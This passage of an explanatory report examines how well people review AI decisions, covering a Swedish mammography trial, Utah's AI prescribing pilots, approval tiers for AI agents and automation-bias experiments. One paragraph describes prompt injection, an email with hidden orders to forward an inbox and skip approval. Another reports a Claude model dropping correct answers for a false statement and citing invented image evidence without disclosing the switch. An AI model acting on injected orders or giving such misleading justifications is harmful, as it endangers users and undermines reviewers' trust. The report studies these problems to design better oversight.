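Lonkar shows that the upper limit on the risk stays above zero even when a sample contains no errors. By a common rule of thumb, that limit is 3 divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. After 300 findings without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

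### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans needed two readers. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

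In the routing formula, c is the cost of a second reading, and p is the chance that the first radiologist misread the scan.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers, the cancers doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

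| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than under standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support stayed within that limit. Lund University announced fewer missed cancers, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

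The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted cautiously, because sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have made anyone ill. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with early detection but doesn't prove it.

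The trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the scans. A radiologist read every scan, and the score decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The trial is good evidence for moving a scarce second check to where it is most useful, but it did not test leaving low-risk scans unread.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a rule that gradually removes the doctor's approval. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which an AI writes new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month and submit health information and photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment. Cases go to a clinician if the treatment is not applied to the skin or the patient doesn't improve, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

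In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a doctor checks each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors then check prescriptions after the AI has issued them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this second stage lasts until the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers roughly the next 500. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

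Only the reviews in the opening stage are checkpoints in the strict sense. A doctor who finds a mistake later can stop the treatment but can't prevent the patient from starting it. That is usually tolerable for an acne cream, because a patient who develops a rash can stop using it.

These samples are small for judging safety. If doctors found no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Fadul says the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, which would put a much tighter limit on the error rate if those cases resemble the live ones. As Fadul describes them, the stages advance with the number of patients, not with a measured error rate. A stricter rule would also require doctors to have overturned less than a set share of prescriptions.

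The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Bearing some of the cost of mistakes gives Nolla a reason to care about escaped errors, whereas the benefits agency lacks that reason when claimants bear the loss. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients served and the outcomes seen.

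Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew about 190 common medicines by AI. Clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of cases, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, since the AI's good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how it will do with antidepressants. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a later phase will rely on random sampling. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Members of the board helped to develop the Nolla pilot.

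### Approval tiers for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, such as searching a mailbox, paying an invoice and deleting a file. Reviewing only the final result would be too late to stop the payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should check permission each time an agent calls an outside tool, rather than give the agent broad access at the start and trust it from then on. A person can't approve every call, so an organisation needs a rule for which actions to send to a reviewer.

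Such a rule would rely mostly on stakes, since the harm an action can do is often easier to judge beforehand than the chance that the agent has made a mistake. It might divide actions into tiers like these, with limits that each organisation would set for itself:

| | Agent acts alone | Agent acts, but a person can undo it | A person approves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Prepares a payment without sending it | Schedules up to £100 to a known supplier for the next day | Pays a new recipient or a larger sum |
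| Deletions | Deletes temporary files it created | Moves other files to a bin for 30 days | Deletes files permanently or touches backups |
| Messages | Writes a draft | Queues a note to a colleague for ten minutes | Writes to customers or sends personal data |

The middle tier saves reviewers' time by making mistakes reversible, as the benefits agency could do by delaying its deductions. This works only if someone checks the decision before the delay ends. Reading data mostly belongs in the lowest tier, but Surapani and colleagues insist that it also needs authorisation, because an agent that reads a confidential file may later disclose it.

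The software that enforces the tiers should be separate from the agent. An email can contain hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the inbox to a stranger, and an agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack is called prompt injection. If the agent decided which of its actions needed approval, the same email could also cause it to skip approval.

Assigning each action to a tier on its own can miss harm that builds up over many actions. An agent that makes 50 payments of £90 stays under a £100 limit each time but spends £4,500 in total. An organisation can cap the daily total for payments, but a cap on information is harder to write because several harmless messages may together reveal a secret. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

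## How well people catch AI errors

A routing rule determines only which cases a person sees. The benefits agency assumes that caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong findings they review, but researchers have measured widely varying rates. In one experiment, when the software's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of scans correctly and the least experienced 19.8%. With its other figures unchanged, the agency gains from reviewing every finding only if caseworkers catch more than about 25% of the errors, so the reviewers' skill can determine whether a checkpoint is worth having.

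Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves a false overpayment finding. She makes an omission error by failing to notice something because the system didn't flag it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting software's advice when it is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

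### Following wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each scan, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

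| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an employer could not have told from those cases alone which readers were better at catching errors. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, that could send healthy women for unnecessary tests. These figures compare accuracy on scans with right and wrong suggestions, rather than accuracy with and without AI, so part of the gap could exist because the scans with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

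*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* does compare the same readers with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), and the software sometimes marked one that wasn't there. Without the software, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as clearly normal. With its false marks, they rated only 7 that way. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19, though with so few readers, one or two unusually careful ones could account for that last result. Experience seems to help in both studies, but in mammography even the experts gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

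### Missing what the system left out

A false mark shows the reviewer where to look, but if the software misses a tumour, the reviewer has to find it without help in a scan the software has just presented as normal.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study of people reading mammograms. When the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the typical reader's sensitivity, or share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that many of them stopped searching too early to see the evidence, rather than weighing it and siding with the software.

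When AI misses something, good reviewers' accuracy can suffer most, because they would have caught more on their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest, effects that an average across all readers would have hidden.

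An AI summary that leaves out a late wage payment could lead a caseworker to miss it, just as a radiologist can miss a cancer on a scan the AI has cleared. Most experiments on automation bias measure how many people follow wrong advice, so researchers know less about how well people catch omissions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

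The experts' final estimates rose by about 4.4 points for every 10-point increase in the AI's estimate. The experts gave their own earlier judgement only slightly more weight than the AI's. Under time pressure, the AI's effect grew from 4.1 to 4.8 points.

Giving about half the weight to good advice is reasonable, and on average it helped. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But about half of the AI's estimates were far off, and the experts moved towards those too, though less strongly.

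Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert first judged correctly whether the sample met that threshold, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught the other 93% of errors. In another 29 assessments, the AI changed an expert's yes-or-no answer from wrong to right. So when advice changed the answer, it did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. An organisation that measured only the average accuracy of estimates could easily miss this harm.

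The countdown didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. This difference is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases.

Checking also takes effort. A caseworker can approve a finding at once, but checking it means opening the payslips and perhaps ringing the employer. Automation bias tends to grow as advice becomes harder to verify, according to research that Roy and colleagues cite. Haste can make the problem worse, as it did among the pathology experts, although earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues review had mixed results.

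Software can make agreement easier still. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first, then confirm or modify it without having to record their own judgement. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. High agreement does not prove bias, because staff should agree with a tool whenever it is right. But a process like this does not record what they would have decided alone.

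Making a system more accurate can lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch, because past accuracy builds trust. A caseworker who has approved 200 correct findings in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so to look less closely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors from this kind of trust with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

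Few experiments last long enough to show how reviewers' behaviour changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Reviewers may come to approve everything, but they may also lose trust in a system that makes mistakes early on, or learn to ignore one that raises too many alarms.

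Rare errors are also hard to spot because reviewers get almost no practice at catching them. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each finding reviews 24 in an eight-hour day. If 4% are wrong, she sees about one error a day. If the agency improves the system until only 0.4% are wrong, she sees about one every two working weeks, and she may not learn whether she caught it.

### Rejecting good advice

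Wrongly rejecting a system's output can be as dangerous as wrongly accepting it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether letting people change a recommendation improves decisions. They gave 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, short profiles of American teenagers and asked them to predict each teenager's ranking in a national maths test. Participants received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. The recommendation automatically became the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

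The two kinds of recommendation were almost identical, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the changes people made. The recommendations alone were off by an average of 17.4 places on a scale of 100, while the predictions that people could change were off by 18.0. People's changes made the predictions slightly less accurate, although review is supposed to improve them.

The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often (60%) than the rest (64%). When they did adjust a bad recommendation, they also moved it less. This was true whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person.

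However, Sele and Chugunova's participants had almost no way to tell which recommendations were bad. They had the same nine facts about each student as the model, no expertise in American schools and no feedback on their performance. The experiment is good evidence against adding a reviewer who has no more information than the system, but weak evidence about a caseworker who can find out more, for example by phoning an employer.

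It also suggested why organisations may keep such reviewers anyway. Participants chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could change its recommendations. Those who could change them also felt more confident in their predictions, although these were less accurate.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

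In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets switched to it, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also responded more than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

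Military training may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. None of them was an experienced officer choosing a real target.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The true rate is probably lower, because the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If they kept that correct answer, they would have been counted as rejecting correct advice. I infer this from the number of trials: five easy rounds for 236 cadets, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, comes to about 524, close to the 516 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

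### When reviewers have their own preferences

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

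About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which AI it came from, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, so the warning made little difference. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men over women. Their own preferences still affected their choices with either system.

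The professionals picked the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades clearly favoured that person. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's advice had only a weak influence, but it was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

Neither label fits the result well. The generic AI was better than the fair one at predicting who would perform well, so a professional who followed it wasn't making a factual mistake, but its advice was unfair. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude can recognise discrimination and still approve it, so being better at spotting it would not raise the catch rate.

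### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. These courts provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because judges often disagree with the score and researchers can follow what happens next.

If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. But some judges release more people than others. When courts assign cases at random, researchers can use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people jailed by strict judges would have done.

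In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used random assignment to study bail decisions in a US city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews what set the better judges apart. These judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges also used extra facts, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct. The sample included only 62 judges, so the 10% is about six people.

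The first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court covered 1,891 cases. When the score was available, the court followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant difference in wrongful releases or wrongful detentions between cases with and without the score. One explanation is that the tool wasn't very good, since its recommendations had a higher error rate than the unaided decisions. Ignoring them in the other 30% of cases may well have been sensible. Wang and Baiocchi describe the trial as an experiment with a single judge, which makes it weak evidence about how other judges would respond.

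Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on these tools. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. This suggests that officials don't always become more deferential, but judges are unusually independent, and a benefits caseworker with a daily quota may behave differently.

Judges also respond to the risk of blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a court where judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice risks less blame if that person offends.

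Public attention can make people follow an algorithm's advice more often without improving the results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

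### Reviewers who caught the errors

The best evidence in favour of review comes from an accident with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child as at high risk of being removed from home, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

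The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero instead of a family's history, so the tool had shown some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if that meant asking a supervisor for approval.

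Nobody had told the workers about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the case. They could do this because they heard the caller describe what was happening to the child and could look up the family's correct history in the county's own systems, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out in its summary of the study. A worker who had received only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

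Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, so some were harmless. The study also defines an error as a gap between the score shown and the score the tool should have produced. The study is good evidence that people can detect a broken tool, but it doesn't show how many children were safer as a result.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of clerical mistakes in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers may therefore catch errors that hurt the person concerned at a different rate from errors that help them.

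### Why the results differ

Differences in what reviewers know independently of the AI explain much of the variation. The hotline workers had the caller's account and the correct records, and the best judges had details from the case file. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information that the model lacked. The radiologists had the scan, but as far as they knew, the AI had it too.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. Wang and Baiocchi cite the meta-analysis as evidence that people often use algorithms in ways that waste the strengths of the person or the algorithm.

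A reviewer can still help without being better than the system overall. A caseworker might be worse than the software at comparing thousands of payroll records, but know that a particular shop pays its staff late. She improves the results if she overrides the system only when she has that kind of knowledge. The less successful judges were also free to override the system, but did so too broadly.

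The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a true answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. This fits the contrast between the radiologists and the judges. A judge can always decide that a particular defendant is an exception, and nothing on record at the time can prove her wrong.

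The benefits agency's findings are closer to diagnosis, since the claimant either was overpaid or was not. Its caseworkers are therefore more likely to approve wrong findings than to reject correct ones. But unlike a radiologist taking a second look at a blurred scan, a caseworker can settle the question with a payslip. How often caseworkers catch errors will depend heavily on whether they open the payslip.

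### What changes with newer models

Most of these experiments used simulated advice, simple statistical models or image software with frequent errors. In the mammography experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the aircraft experiment about half were. Organisations wouldn't knowingly use a system that was wrong this often for consequential decisions. Partly for this reason, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice.

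A more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch but more correct outputs to overturn by mistake, so review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the benefits agency's new model is wrong in only 0.4% of its 100,000 findings, and caseworkers perform as before. They catch 240 of the 400 errors and wrongly overturn 996 correct findings. Review therefore raises the number of wrong outcomes from 400 to 1,156. The errors they catch save claimants £480,000, but the wrongly overturned findings cost the agency £498,000, before it pays for the reviews.

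Even this assumes that caseworkers still catch 60% of the errors. They would probably catch fewer, because they would have more reason to trust the system and less practice at finding its faults. The agency can't estimate how many fewer from the experiments, because none of them used errors nearly this rare.

The remaining errors may also look more convincing. The older tools produced a score or a mark on a scan, whereas a language model can write a confident explanation for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

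A small experiment on AI models gives some idea of how hard their errors can be to catch. Roy and colleagues asked four of Anthropic's Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false statement attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. In its written reasons, it seldom mentioned any conflict with the statement and usually cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer.

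In one case, the model first described the curve of the patient's diaphragm as normal. After the false statement, it reported that the curve was lost. A doctor who checked the answer by reading the explanation would have found a specific, sensible observation that supported it. The doctor would have had to look at the scan to see that the observation was false.

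## Designing and testing a checkpoint

How an organisation sets up a checkpoint partly determines whether a doctor looks at the scan or a caseworker looks at the payslip. The organisation decides what reviewers see first, how long they have, and what happens when they disagree with the system. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, mostly with volunteers doing simplified tasks. For others, the best evidence comes from a few real cases.

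### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system's own output. This mattered at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a fault produced some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Among the investigated calls, the county took on more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

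The workers had access to the county's records and had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so newer staff might not do as well. The tool displayed only a score. If it had also shown the data behind the score, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

For the benefits agency, this suggests putting the payslips and the claimant's own reports on the first screen, not behind a link under the system's summary. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess their own oversight, adds that the screen should hide sensitive data the reviewer doesn't need. Here, that would mean hiding a claimant's medical history from a caseworker who is checking wages.

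### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of it with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

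In one version, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds to see it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Of the other participants, some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
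|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected but barely changed accuracy across all questions. Even with forcing, people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have without the AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67%, so people seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

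That trade-off would suit only some cases at the benefits agency. Suppose forcing raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points and the false-overturn rate by 5. On an average finding, the extra errors caught would save £15 and the extra false overturns would cost £24. Among the riskiest 20,000 findings, where 14% are wrong, the same changes would save £53 and cost about £22 per finding. The agency should therefore consider forcing for its riskiest findings first.

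Reviewers may not welcome forcing designs. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a manager who picks the design staff prefer could easily pick a bad one. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on judging violence risk in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people, particularly those who dislike demanding mental work.

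A person who decides before seeing the AI's output can still defer to it afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who graded mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a grade because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

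In its 2025 report, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's answer, when the task isn't urgent. This is hard to do at the benefits agency because the queue contains only cases the system has flagged as overpayments, so a caseworker knows the system's answer before she opens the file. The agency could fix this by mixing in cases the system had cleared, which would require extra reviews but also uncover some of the overpayments the system missed.

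### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is supposed to show a reviewer where the system went wrong. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in hiring. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and personnel staff judged whether job applicants met a list of criteria. Some received advice, which was correct for three-quarters of the CVs.

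In three of the experiments, some participants also received an explanation, either a heatmap highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's advice or bars showing how well the applicant met each criterion. People in these experiments judged 61% to 63% of CVs correctly when the advice was wrong, compared with 71% to 73% without advice. Explanations raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points and didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice. People who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed correct advice, so asking reviewers whether they trust a suggestion is a poor way to find errors.

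Explanations don't seem to help experts much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when they also saw an image of the areas that had influenced the AI. The last gain was small enough to be due to chance. The EDPS report describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

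*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, that help explain these failures. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation such as "Income doubled in March" leaves a caseworker to redo the comparison herself. If the system lists the two wage payments with their dates and links to both payslips, she can spot the late payment in a minute.

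The evidence on confidence scores is mixed. The EDPS checklist recommends displaying them, and *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which a score helped people judge when to trust the model. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure. A high score could also do harm by leading a caseworker to skip the payslips when the system is wrong. An agency should at least check that its scores are well calibrated before showing them.

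### Time to review

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives an example of an impossible workload. A reviewer with 100 reports to review a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read 21 pages a minute. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods for staff who handle high-stakes or distressing decisions.

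Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check something. Cecil and colleagues repeated their first heatmap experiment with a different time limit, and accuracy when the advice was wrong hardly changed (61.1% and 62.1%). In the meal experiment, making people wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's suggestion worked about as well as having them answer first. Time to think may therefore help more before people see the AI's answer than after.

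Ten more minutes on a finding would cost the benefits agency £7.50. Each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth 80p on an average finding, so the extra time would have to raise the rate by more than nine points to pay for itself. Among the riskiest 20,000 findings, a point is worth £2.80, so an increase of three points would be enough.

### Permission to disagree

Authority to override a system does little good if staff get into trouble for using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

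A moderate obstacle to overriding an AI tool doesn't always stop people from doing so. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating calls that the tool had flagged, yet they investigated only 66% of these calls, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Every worker needed this approval, so the figures don't show how many more errors workers would have corrected without the requirement.

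If a caseworker can approve a finding with one click but must write a paragraph to override it, she has a reason to approve it. The agency could ask her to write one line for either decision, such as which payslip she checked.

The EDPS checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers halt the entire system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. A caseworker who sees five misdated payslips from the same payroll company in one morning can override those five findings, and with this authority she can also protect the claimants whose files she hasn't opened.

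### Two reviewers and a tie-breaker

For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the checklist recommends that at least two people review each case independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements. In the sequential form of this "four-eyes" review, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision. In the parallel form, neither reviewer knows what the other decided, which prevents one opinion from influencing the other.

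The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can matter more than adding a second reviewer. Suppose that each caseworker at the benefits agency catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct findings, and that one caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

| | Catch rate | False-overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, either can reject a finding | 84% | 2% |
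| Two reviewers, and a third with equal skill settles disagreements | 65% | 0.03% |

The tie-breaker nearly eliminates false overturns but adds only five points to the catch rate, because the third reviewer also misses 40% of errors. A senior colleague who knows the case is disputed and has time to phone the employer should do better. In practice, both catch rates would probably be lower than those in the table, since people who read the same file tend to miss the same things.

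In breast screening, an AI system can act as one of the two reviewers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI rather than a person. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found, and final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. The article also cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The number of cancers found stayed about the same, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, so part of the saved work moved to the people who settled disagreements.

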